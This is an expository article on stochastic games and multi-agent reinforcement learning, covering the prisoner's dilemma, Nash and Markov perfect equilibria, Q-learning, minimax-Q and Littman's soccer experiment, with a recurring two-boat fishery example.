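# Stochastic games, multi-agent reinforcement learning and the problem of self-governance

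## Games, repeated decisions and learning from reward

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several agents who act repeatedly in a shared environment. Their joint actions change the environment, which changes what each agent can gain later. It is the standard model in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error alongside one another. It also provides a precise way to state the old political problem of self-governance, which is how agents with no authority above them can reach arrangements that are good for them all and keep to them.

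Stochastic games combine two older theories. Game theory studies several agents whose results depend on one another's choices, and in its simplest form they choose only once. The theory of Markov decision processes studies a single agent who chooses many times in a world that changes in response.

### One-shot games

A one-shot game has a finite set of agents, each with a finite set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every possible combination of the agents' actions. All agents act once, simultaneously. A payoff measures how much an agent wants an outcome, counting everything the agent cares about, so an agent who cares about a neighbour's losses has different payoffs from one who does not.

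The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each suspect can stay silent or confess. Game theorists label silence "cooperate" and confession "defect", since silence is what helps the partner. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses these payoffs, with the row agent's number first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
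|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others choose. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is Row's best response either way, and by symmetry it is Column's too. So both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the 5 the temptation, the 3 the reward, the 1 the punishment and the 0 the sucker payoff. Any four payoffs ranked in that order lead to the same result. When the agents meet repeatedly, the sizes of the gaps between the payoffs also matter.

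A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent would raise its payoff by 2 by defecting while the other still cooperated. Both agents would gain by leaving mutual defection together, but it is still an equilibrium because the definition considers only changes by a single agent.

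In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. He contrasted this with cooperative games, in which players can talk and form coalitions, and an umpire enforces their agreements. With an umpire, two prisoners would agree to stay silent and collect 3 each. Self-governance concerns players who want that result but have no umpire to enforce their agreement.

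Some games have no equilibrium in definite actions. In matching pennies, each of two agents shows one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, so whatever they show, one of them would rather have shown the other side. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action. If Row shows heads with probability p, Column expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails, and these are equal only at p = 1/2. At any other p, one side is strictly better for Column, who would show it every time. Row would then match it every time, and Column would want to switch. The same reasoning applies to Column's probability, so in the only equilibrium each agent shows heads half the time.

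Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved in about one page that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomize among their actions. The proof he published a year later is easy to follow by hand. It defines a rule for adjusting any set of strategies. For each agent, the rule calculates the gain from switching to each action, counting losses as zero, adds these gains to the actions' probabilities, and rescales the results to sum to one. At mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 2, so the weights on cooperating and defecting go from 1 and 0 to 1 and 2, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. The rule maps the space of strategies continuously to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged. That set is an equilibrium, because if any agent could gain by switching, its least profitable action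 in use, which offers no gain, would lose probability.

The theorem does not guarantee that an equilibrium is good for the players, as the prisoner's dilemma shows, or that there is only one. In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 3 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. The proof does not show how the hunters would reach either one.

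### One agent, many decisions

In a Markov decision process, a single agent acts over a sequence of stages. At each stage, the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves at random to its next state. The transition probabilities, which are the chances of moving to each possible next state, depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed.

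The agent tries to maximize the expected total of its rewards, where a reward t stages from now is multiplied by δᵗ and the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting keeps the total finite when the process never ends and gives more weight to rewards that come soon. He also interprets δ as the probability that the process continues for another stage. Under this interpretation, an agent with δ = 0.9 cares equally about every stage but faces a one-in-ten chance that each stage it reaches is the last.

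The following example uses illustrative numbers. A single boat has a fishery to itself, and the stock of fish is either healthy or depleted. On a healthy stock, light fishing earns 3 a season and leaves the stock healthy, while hard fishing earns 5 and leaves it depleted. On a depleted stock, hard fishing earns 1 and keeps it depleted, while staying in port earns 0 and gives the stock a one-in-three chance of recovering by the next season. Let δ be 0.9.

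The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) }

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The value of a state is the expected reward from the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

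We can solve the equation for the fishery by guessing that the patient policy is best and then checking the alternatives. Fishing a healthy stock lightly for ever gives V(healthy) = 3 + 0.9 × V(healthy), so V(healthy) = 30. Waiting in port gives V(depleted) = 0.9 × (1/3 × 30 + 2/3 × V(depleted)), so V(depleted) = 22.5. Hard fishing on a healthy stock is worth 5 + 0.9 × 22.5 = 25.25, which is less than 30. On a depleted stock it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 22.5 = 21.25, which is less than 22.5. Hard fishing is worse in both states, so the guess was right. On a healthy stock, a season of hard fishing brings in an extra 2 but reduces future value by 6.75, which is 0.9 times the difference in value between the two states.

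When δ is below 0.5, the best policy is to fish hard in both states. At δ = 0.4, a healthy stock is worth about 5.67 to a boat that strips it and 5 to a boat that conserves it. The owner strips the stock because they care too little about later seasons, not because a rival forces them to. So a ruined fishery is not by itself evidence that cooperation failed.

The Bellman equation has V on both sides, but discounting makes it possible to solve by repeated substitution. The method starts from any guess for the two values, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. Averaging and taking a maximum cannot enlarge the biggest error in the guess, and multiplying by δ then shrinks it, so each round leaves at most 0.9 of the previous error. If the first guess is zero for both values, the estimate for a healthy stock goes 5, 7.5, 9.75 and on towards 30. Such an updating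 rule is called a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, so the equation has exactly one solution, and an agent that picks a best action in each state according to that solution has an optimal policy. This policy needs neither memory nor randomness, whereas the agents in matching pennies had to randomize.

### Q-learning

The calculation used the one-in-three chance of recovery, which the boat's owner may not know. Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn a good policy from the states it meets and the rewards it gets. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis, does this without estimating the transition probabilities.

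The method keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state and action. The number estimates what the agent will get by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step the agent revises the one entry it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + δ · max over b of Q(s′, b))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The last bracket is a new estimate of the quantity stored in the old entry, calculated from r and the table's current value for s′. The agent moves the old entry a fraction α of the way towards this new estimate.

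Suppose every entry in the boat's table starts at zero and α is 1/2 the first time each entry is updated. In its first season the boat fishes a healthy stock hard and earns 5, so the entry for hard fishing becomes 2.5. The stock is now depleted. The boat stays in port for the second season and the stock recovers, so the entry for staying in port becomes 1/2 × (0 + 0.9 × 2.5) = 1.125. In the third season the boat fishes lightly, earns 3 and leaves the stock healthy, so the entry for light fishing becomes 1/2 × (3 + 0.9 × 2.5) = 2.625. Light fishing now ranks above hard fishing on a healthy stock in the table, though both entries are far below their true values of 30 and 25.25. The ranking is partly luck, because the stock recovered the first time the boat stayed in port.

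Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to the true values with probability 1 if certain conditions hold. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The infinite sum lets the estimate move far enough to correct a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of noise shrink to zero.

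Their proof uses a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate from one step of experience. The cards are stacked in order, with the latest on top and the starting table at the bottom. To take action a in state s, a player goes down the deck to the first card that records a in s and tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the card's reward and moves to its next state, keeping only the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks further down. A player who reaches the bottom collects the starting estimate for a in s. Watkins and Dayan showed that the entries in the Q-learning table are exactly the optimal values of this game. They then showed that as the deck grows, the game's probabilities and rewards approach those of the real environment, so the table converges to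 the environment's optimal values.

The deck's odds approach the real odds only because the real odds stay fixed. Every card for a given state and action is drawn from the same distribution, so a large enough set of cards approximates it. If the stock's chance of recovery had drifted between the early cards and the late ones, the deck would mix samples from different distributions, and the table would have no single set of values to approach. Proofs by other routes also need fixed odds. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) relies on one outside result from stochastic approximation, the theory of iterative methods that work from noisy data, and it too proves convergence for a Markov decision process, whose odds are fixed by definition.

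The guarantee also assumes that the estimates are stored in a table, so it does not cover versions of Q-learning that use neural networks, including the deep Q-network that played Atari games at a superhuman level in 2015. Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge when the estimates are stored in other ways.

### Other learners in the environment

Suppose a second boat joins the first, and its crew follows a fixed policy that depends only on the state of the stock. The theory still applies. The first boat faces different odds and rewards from before, but they are constant, so its problem is still a Markov decision process and Q-learning will find its best response. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with one-shot games in which one agent's action is fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting if Column always cooperates, and 0 for cooperating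 and 1 for defecting if Column always defects, so defecting is better in both cases. In the stag hunt, the best choice depends on the partner. If the partner always hunts the stag, joining in earns 4 and hunting a hare earns 3. If the partner always hunts hares, going for the stag earns 1 and hunting a hare earns 3.

If the second crew is also learning, it changes its policy after seeing each season's results, which depend partly on what the first boat did. The cards in each boat's deck then come from a fishery that the other boat keeps changing. According to Garrido-Merchán, the common practice of treating other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are fixed, but wrong when all agents are learning at once during training.

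Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has an equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others', but it doesn't explain how agents would reach one. Q-learning leads an agent to its best response if the rest of its environment, including the other agents' strategies, stays fixed. This leaves open what happens when all the agents learn at the same time, since each is then a changing part of the others' environment.

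## The stochastic game and what it represents of interacting learners

A stochastic game describes the part of a situation that stays the same while the players learn. When the crews of two fishing boats learn alongside each other, for example, a given pair of catches has the same effect on a given fish stock in any season. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the stochastic game the first general dynamic model of a game. Computer scientists often call it a Markov game.

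### The definition

A stochastic game has six components:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n
- a set of states
- a set of actions for each agent
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agents take joint action a in state s
- a reward function rᵢ(s, a) for each agent i
- a discount factor δ between 0 and 1

A joint action is a list with one action from each agent. At each stage all the agents observe the state and act simultaneously. Each receives its own reward, and the environment moves at random to its next state. (Models with partial observation drop the assumption that everyone sees the state.)

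A stochastic game differs from a Markov decision process in two ways. The transition probabilities depend on the actions of all agents, and each agent has its own reward function. According to Garrido-Merchán, everything hard about multi-agent reinforcement learning follows from these two differences.

The discount factor is slightly odd in the list because it describes how agents value future rewards rather than how the environment works. Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave it out of the game's definition and introduce it with the agents' objectives. A modeller can also give each agent its own discount factor.

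A stationary policy πᵢ assigns a probability to each of agent i's actions in each state. If π stands for the policies of all the agents, agent i's value from state s is

Vᵢ(s; π) = E[ r₀ + δ · r₁ + δ² · r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the reward agent i receives t stages from now, and the expectation covers the randomness in the policies and the transitions. Each agent wants its own value to be as large as possible. But the value depends on all the policies, and Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, trace the difference between single-agent and multi-agent solutions to this dependence. Nobody can call a policy optimal without assuming something about what the other agents do.

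### A fishery with two boats

*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* notes that fisheries are an established application of stochastic games. The example here has two boats and uses different numbers from the single-boat fishery. The stock is either plentiful or depleted, and each season each boat chooses to restrain itself or to overfish. In each pair of payoffs, the first boat's payoff comes first.

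| | Payoffs, plentiful stock | Chance it stays plentiful | Payoffs, depleted stock | Chance it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 3, 3 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| **Only the first overfishes** | 4, 1 | 1/2 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| **Only the second overfishes** | 1, 4 | 1/2 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| **Both overfish** | 2, 2 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

When the stock is plentiful, a single season is a prisoner's dilemma. A boat that shows restraint lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other boat's by 2, whatever the other does. When the stock is depleted, restraint still lowers the boat's own payoff by 1 but gives the other boat nothing that season. Its only benefit then is that the stock can recover, which requires both boats to show restraint.

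Biologists use games of the same form. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* models two players who move between a more and a less profitable prisoner's dilemma, depending on how many of them cooperated. The less profitable game is milder than the depleted fishery, because cooperation there still gives the partner more than the cooperator loses.

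Let δ be 0.9. If both boats always restrain, a plentiful stock is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each. If both always overfish, each gets 2 in the first season and 1 in every later season, which is worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. If the first always overfishes and the second always restrains, the stock survives each season with probability 1/2 and never recovers once it is gone. The first boat's value then satisfies V = 4 + 0.9 × (V/2 + 10/2), so V is about 15.5, while the second boat's value is about 1.8. The second boat always restrains in both the first and third cases, but its value is about 28 lower in the third because the first boat overfishes.

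### Special cases

With one agent, the joint action is just that agent's action, and the game is a Markov decision process. The same holds if every other agent has only one action available in each state.

When a stochastic game has only one state, every transition returns to it and the agents play the same one-shot game repeatedly. A fishery whose stock could never run down would be a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, a stationary policy must use the same probabilities every round. To cooperate until the partner defects, an agent must remember past play, which a stationary policy does not allow.

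If all the agents have the same reward function, the game is a team problem. Suppose the two boats pool their catch and each takes the total as its reward. When the stock is plentiful, a season brings 6 if both restrain, 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does. A single planner who controls both boats faces an ordinary Markov decision process whose actions are joint actions. The best plan is for both to restrain, which is worth 60.

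It is tempting to conclude that agents with identical rewards can each run a single-agent algorithm and leave it at that. Yang and Wang write that such algorithms can be applied safely in this setting. That is too strong, as Garrido-Merchán shows with a one-state game in which both agents receive the number in the cell:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
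| **B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

A planner picks A for both agents and collects 10. Suppose instead that each agent learns separately, starting while its partner still tries all three actions equally often. A then yields −3.3 on average, B −4.7 and C 1.3. Each agent therefore moves towards C, and once both are there they collect 4 and neither gains by switching alone. Agents with shared interests have no conflict, but they still have to coordinate.

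### Shapley's solution of the zero-sum case

Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, solved the opposite extreme, where two agents have exactly opposed payoffs. One reward function r is then enough, with Row trying to raise the total reward and Column trying to lower it. Shapley assumed finitely many states and actions, and at every step a positive chance that play ends, whatever the players do (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Stochastic game*). A constant chance of ending has the same effect as a discount factor.

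His solution builds on a 1928 result about one-shot games, John von Neumann's proof that every finite zero-sum matrix game has a value. This is a number v such that Row has a mixed strategy that guarantees an average payoff of at least v, and Column has one that holds Row's average payoff to at most v. In matching pennies the value is 0, and each player secures it by showing heads with probability 1/2.

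Raghavan pictures a stochastic game as a passage from one matrix game to another, where the next matrix depends on the current one and on the entry the players select. The difficulty is that the entries in the current matrix do not show what the next matrix is worth. Shapley's method is to suppose for a moment that the worth of every state, V(s′), is already known. A single stage in state s is then an ordinary matrix game. When Row plays a and Column plays b, the entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of what follows, and the value of this matrix has to be V(s):

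V(s) = val { r(s, a, b) + δ · Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′) }

Here "val" is the value of the matrix whose rows are Row's actions and whose columns are Column's. This is the Bellman equation with "val" in place of the maximum. In *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sorin calls the right-hand side the Shapley operator.

Garrido-Merchán works through an example with two states, in which play alternates between the states whatever the agents do and δ is 0.9. In the first state the agents play matching pennies, which has value 0. In the second, Row receives 0 or 3 from its first action and 2 or −1 from its second, depending on Column's choice. If Row plays its first action with probability p, it expects 2 − 2p against Column's first action and 4p − 1 against Column's second. Both equal 1 at p = 1/2, so the second matrix has value 1. The equations are therefore V(first) = 0.9 × V(second)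 and V(second) = 1 + 0.9 × V(first), so V(first) is about 4.74 and V(second) is about 5.26.

In most games the actions affect the next state, so the matrices depend on the unknown values. Repeated substitution still works, for nearly the same reason as with one agent. If two guesses at V differ by at most ε in any state, the matrices they produce differ by at most δε in any entry. A mixed strategy that guarantees Row some amount in one matrix guarantees at least that amount minus δε in the other, because averaging cannot enlarge the gap. So the values of the matrices differ by at most δε, the operator is a contraction, and exactly one V satisfies the equation. In the example, if both states start at zero, successive rounds give 0 and 1, then 0.9 and 1, then 0.9 and 1.81, and so on towards 4.74 and 5.26.

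We can now show that V is what Row can secure over the whole game. Suppose Row uses, in every state, the optimal mixed strategy for that state's matrix. Whatever Column does, Row's expected reward this stage plus the discounted expected worth of the next state is at least V(s). The same inequality applies at every later stage, so after t stages Row's expected discounted rewards so far, plus δᵗ times the expected worth of the state it has reached, are still at least V(s). The δᵗ term shrinks to zero as t grows, so Row's expected discounted reward over the whole game is at least V(s). This holds even if Column's choices depend on past play or the stage number. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that Column can hold Row to at most V(s). Both agents therefore have optimal policies that are stationary, though they may need to randomize.

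The value of the game is the payoff Row can guarantee, but Row can earn more. In the two-state example, Garrido-Merchán fixes a pair of policies under which Row earns 6.71 from the first state instead of 4.74, because Column plays badly. A score from a match between two policies therefore measures how they do against each other, and is weak evidence of how either would do against another opponent.

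### Minimax-Q and the soccer experiment

Shapley's method requires knowing the transition probabilities and the rewards. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman combined the method with Q-learning to produce an algorithm that learns from play. This brought stochastic games to machine learning.

The algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a, o) for each state, each action a of its own and each action o of the opponent. After a stage in which the agent receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it revises one entry:

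Q(s, a, o) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a, o) + α · (r + δ · V(s′))

It then treats the entries for state s as a matrix game and solves that game by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The solution gives the agent's new mixed strategy in s and the new V(s), the amount that strategy guarantees if the table is right. Suppose the table for some state holds the matrix from Garrido-Merchán's second state, with entries 0, 3, 2 and −1. Minimax-Q sets V to 1, the amount Row can secure by playing each row with equal probability, because Row can get the 3 only if Column plays the column that contains it.

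Littman tested the algorithm on a small version of soccer. Two players occupy different squares of a four-by-five grid, and one has the ball. Each turn, both players choose to move north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the two moves happen in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put, and the ball goes to the other player. Carrying the ball into the correct goal scores a point, after which the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

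Standing in the attacker's way is thus a good defence, and a defender who can predict the attacker's move can block it indefinitely. An attacker who chooses at random between two moves will sometimes get past. Being unpredictable helps in soccer, as it does in matching pennies, so the game is a fair test of an algorithm that learns mixed strategies.

Littman trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used minimax-Q and two used ordinary Q-learning, which keeps no record of the opponent's action. For each algorithm, one policy trained against a player who moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same kind. He then froze all four and tested them against a random player, against a policy he had written by hand, and against a challenger that used Q-learning to find the weaknesses of that particular policy. The percentages are shares of completed games won:

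| Policy | Against random play | Against the hand-built policy | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimax-Q, trained against random play** | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| **Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q** | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| **Q-learning, trained against random play** | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| **Q-learning, trained against Q-learning** | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The last column matters most. Each policy was frozen, so its challenger faced a Markov decision process. The challengers found a perfect defence against both Q-learning policies, which never scored. One of these policies had looked like the best of the four against the hand-built policy, but Littman inspected it and found that its defence suited that opponent by luck.

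The minimax-Q policies held up much better but were not optimal. An optimal policy should break even against any challenger, because the game is symmetric. Littman described the better of the two as only barely beatable, though it lost five of every eight completed games. He thought a million steps of training had not been enough. His learning rate also shrank by a constant factor at every step. This was practical for a run of fixed length, but it made the sum of the learning rates finite, so the convergence theorem for Q-learning would not have applied.

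In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalled that he could not prove in 1994 that minimax-Q converges, and that he did so later with Csaba Szepesvári. He had also thought he was generalizing Markov decision processes, and learned only afterwards that Shapley's model, with its convergence proof, predates them.

The retrospective discusses two criticisms of the experiment. One is that freezing the policies is artificial, because an agent that keeps learning can correct a habit once an opponent starts to exploit it. Littman thought it reasonable to test agents both ways, and the 1994 paper had already noted that an opponent can teach a continually adapting learner a bad policy and then exploit it. The other is that an opponent influences which states the learner visits, so the learner may have seen little of the game before the test. Littman preferred a later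 algorithm, R-Max, on this point. R-Max builds its own estimate of the game and assigns the largest possible reward to whatever it has rarely tried, which draws it towards unfamiliar states. In zero-sum games it acts near-optimally in all but a polynomially bounded number of steps.

He was less content about games that are not zero-sum. He had expected to have something to say about them by the next conference deadline, but twenty-five years later he wrote that it was still not clear that they "can be meaningfully solved".

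### Why learning is non-stationary in a fixed game

The two-boat fishery is one of these games. Its table of payoffs and odds never changes, yet a boat learning in it cannot rely on constant odds. Suppose the second boat restrains itself with probability q when the stock is plentiful. If the first boat restrains itself too, the stock stays plentiful with probability (1 + q)/2, which ranges from 1/2 when q is 0 to 1 when q is 1. As the second boat learns, q changes, and so do the odds the first boat faces.

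In general, the odds that one agent experiences are those of the game averaged over what the others do:

P₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

P on the right is constant. P₁ is constant only if π₂ is.

A change in the second boat's behavior can reverse which action is better for the first. Suppose the stock is currently plentiful and the first boat acts optimally after the current season. If the second boat always restrains itself, restraint is worth 30 to the first boat and overfishing 29.65. If the second boat always overfishes, restraint is worth 10.45 and overfishing 11. A Q-table with exactly correct values for a partner that always restrains itself therefore has the wrong values for one that always overfishes, and it ranks the wrong action higher.

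A partner whose behaviour depends on the past does not necessarily cause this trouble. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates at first and then copies the other agent's last action. Garrido-Merchán considers an agent that meets it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.6. Because tit-for-tat is a fixed rule whose memory the agent can see, the agent can treat the partner's next action as the state, which gives a Markov decision process with two states. The best policy is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which is worth 7.81, against 7.5 for cooperating throughout.

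A Q-learner also follows a fixed rule, and its memory is its table. In the fishery, that table has four numbers, one for each of two actions in each of two states. The stock, both boats' tables and the current learning rates together form a single random process with fixed transition probabilities. A boat that could read its partner's table and knew its update rule would therefore face a stationary problem, though a very large one. In practice, a boat can't see its partner's table. If both boats tried to model each other this way, each would be modelling a rule that its partner had just replaced with a more elaborate one.

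Minimax-Q avoids part of the difficulty by recording the other agent's action. Each entry in its table is for one joint action in a given state, for which the rewards and transition probabilities are constant. The value of the next state still depends on how both agents will act there, so minimax-Q uses the value it can guarantee against the worst possible opponent. That value depends only on the game, so it doesn't change when the opponent's policy does.

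In the fishery, this stability comes with a low payoff. The worst partner always overfishes, and the most a boat can guarantee itself against that partner is 11, by overfishing too. Two boats running minimax-Q would each settle on this policy and get 11 from a plentiful stock, whereas mutual restraint would give them 30. Littman noted that the zero-sum restriction makes it impossible to study cooperation.

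### What the definition leaves out

All twelve percentages in the soccer table come from the same stochastic game. They differ because the players had different learning algorithms and training partners, neither of which is among the game's six components. A prediction about learners therefore needs a description of how they learn as well as of the game.

The definition also doesn't specify what the agents know when they start. Shapley's players know every payoff and transition probability, and can compute their policies before the first move. Littman's learner starts with lists of the states and both players' actions, along with the discount factor, and has to learn the rest. An ordinary Q-learner can operate without knowing that it has an opponent. Huh and Mohapatra use the term "incomplete information" for settings in which the agents lack common knowledge of the game.

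The definition of a stochastic game includes a fixed set of agents, but real groups gain and lose members, and a computer program can copy itself.

Leaving is fairly easy to represent. The modeller adds an action called "leave" and a set of states in which the boat has left, has no further choices and collects whatever it earns elsewhere. If it earns 1.5 a season elsewhere, leaving is worth 15 at a discount factor of 0.9. The owner would then rather leave than stay in a fishery where both boats always overfish, which is worth 11, but would rather stay in one where both always restrain themselves, which is worth 30.

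Entry can be modelled in the same way, if the list of agents includes everyone who might ever join and the state records who is present. But the number of states grows quickly. With twenty potential boats there are about a million possible memberships, each with two possible conditions of the stock, which makes about two million states. The modeller also has to know in advance who might join and what they would want.

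Copying raises a harder problem, even if a cap on the number of copies keeps the list finite. Suppose one program runs the first boat and a copy of it runs the second. If both programs count the total catch, they face the team problem, in which it is best for both boats to show restraint. If each counts only its own boat's catch, they are in the original fishery, where a program that overfishes alone gains 1 that season and leaves the other worse off. The code and the fish are the same in both cases; only the reward functions differ, and the modeller has to write those down before the game begins.

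The model also gives each agent a separate choice, but exact copies with the same memory and no independent source of randomness will always act alike when they see the same thing. Two such copies on a plentiful stock can get 3 each or 2 each, but never 4 and 1. The test for a Nash equilibrium assumes that one agent can change its policy alone, which neither copy can do while they remain identical. If their policies diverge as they learn from different experiences, the usual test applies again.

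Copying also affects how a group counts its members. If the group judges an arrangement by adding up its members' values, or decides by majority vote, an agent that makes nine copies of itself is counted ten times in the sum or gets ten votes.

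## Equilibrium when every agent knows the game

Suppose every agent knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, and everyone's payoffs and discount factors, and knows that the others know all this too. Game theorists usually predict that such agents will play an equilibrium. In the two-boat fishery, this prediction allows the stock to stay plentiful forever, but it also allows the boats to ruin it in the first season.

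### Equilibrium in policies

The condition for a set of policies π to be a Nash equilibrium from state s is the same as in a one-shot game, with values in place of payoffs:

Vᵢ(s; π) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every policy πᵢ′

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i. The alternative πᵢ′ can be any policy, including one that depends on the date or on past play. When the policies in π are stationary, π is a stationary equilibrium. A stationary equilibrium is a Markov perfect equilibrium if the inequality holds from every state.

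The last condition matters for states that the agents never expect to reach. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose both crews restrain themselves when the stock is plentiful, but when it is depleted the first overfishes and the second restrains itself. If the stock starts out plentiful, these policies are a Nash equilibrium, because each crew gets 30 and neither can get more by changing its policy alone. But if the stock were depleted, both crews would want to change their policies. The first would get 10 by following its policy and 27 by letting the stock recover, and the second would get 0 by following its policy and 10 by overfishing. So these policies are not a Markov perfect equilibrium.

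To verify an equilibrium in stationary policies, it is enough to check departures that last a single stage, even though each agent has infinitely many alternative policies. When the other agents' policies are stationary, agent i faces a Markov decision process. If agent i cannot raise its value in any state by departing for one stage and then returning to its policy, its values satisfy the Bellman equation and are therefore optimal, so longer or more complex departures cannot help either.

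### Why a stationary equilibrium exists

Every finite discounted stochastic game has a Markov perfect equilibrium. Shapley's contraction argument covers only the zero-sum case, because it relies on each state's matrix game having a single value. In other cases, the one-shot game in a state can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so there is no single value to put back into the equation.

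Two consecutive papers in a Hiroshima University journal solved the problem with fixed-point theorems. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, starts from any stationary policies x for all the agents. For each agent, he holds the others' policies fixed and finds the best values the agent could achieve. This is a single-agent problem, so a contraction argument shows that these values are unique. He then defines φ(x) as the set of all stationary policies that achieve them.

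The set φ(x) is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, because any mixture of actions that are best in a state is also best there. If a sequence of policies and a sequence of best responses to them both converge, the second limit is a best response to the first. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that return a set instead of a point, then guarantees that some x belongs to its own φ(x). At that x, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' from every state.

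Fink allowed each agent its own discount factor. Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, allowed infinitely many actions and, instead of discounting, assumed that play always has some minimum chance of stopping.

A more recent proof reuses the adjustment rule from Nash's 1951 paper. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, apply the rule in every state at once and measure an action's gain by how much more the agent would get from taking it for one stage and then returning to its policy. In the fishery with δ = 0.6, if both boats always restrain themselves, a plentiful stock is worth 7.5 to each. Overfishing for one season and then returning to restraint would bring a boat 7.6. The gain is 0.1, so the rule raises the probability of overfishing from 0 to 0.1/1.1, or 1/11. If the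 rule leaves a set of policies unchanged, no agent can gain from a one-stage change, so the policies are an equilibrium.

The equilibrium may require agents to randomize even if they never act at the same time. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) mentions an example by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which two agents each control one state with two actions, and the only stationary equilibrium is mixed. In zero-sum games where the agents take turns, however, both have optimal policies that never randomize, as Shapley had noted.

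Vieille proved in 2000 that when agents care about their long-run average payoff instead of discounting future payoffs, every finite game with two agents still has policies that are approximately an equilibrium over all sufficiently long horizons. For three or more agents, mathematicians have proved this only for special classes of games. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) calls the general question one of the main open problems in game theory.

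### The equilibria of the fishery

Let P and D be a boat's values from a plentiful and a depleted stock. On a plentiful stock, overfishing earns a boat 1 more this season and lowers the stock's chance of staying plentiful by 1/2, whatever the other boat does. So restraint is at least as good as overfishing exactly when

δ · ½ · (P − D) ≥ 1

Suppose both boats always overfish. Then P = 2 + δD and D = 1 + δD, so P − D = 1. The left-hand side is δ/2, which is less than 1, so overfishing is better when the stock is plentiful. When the stock is depleted, a boat that holds back alone gives up 1 and the stock does not recover. Always overfishing is therefore an equilibrium for every δ.

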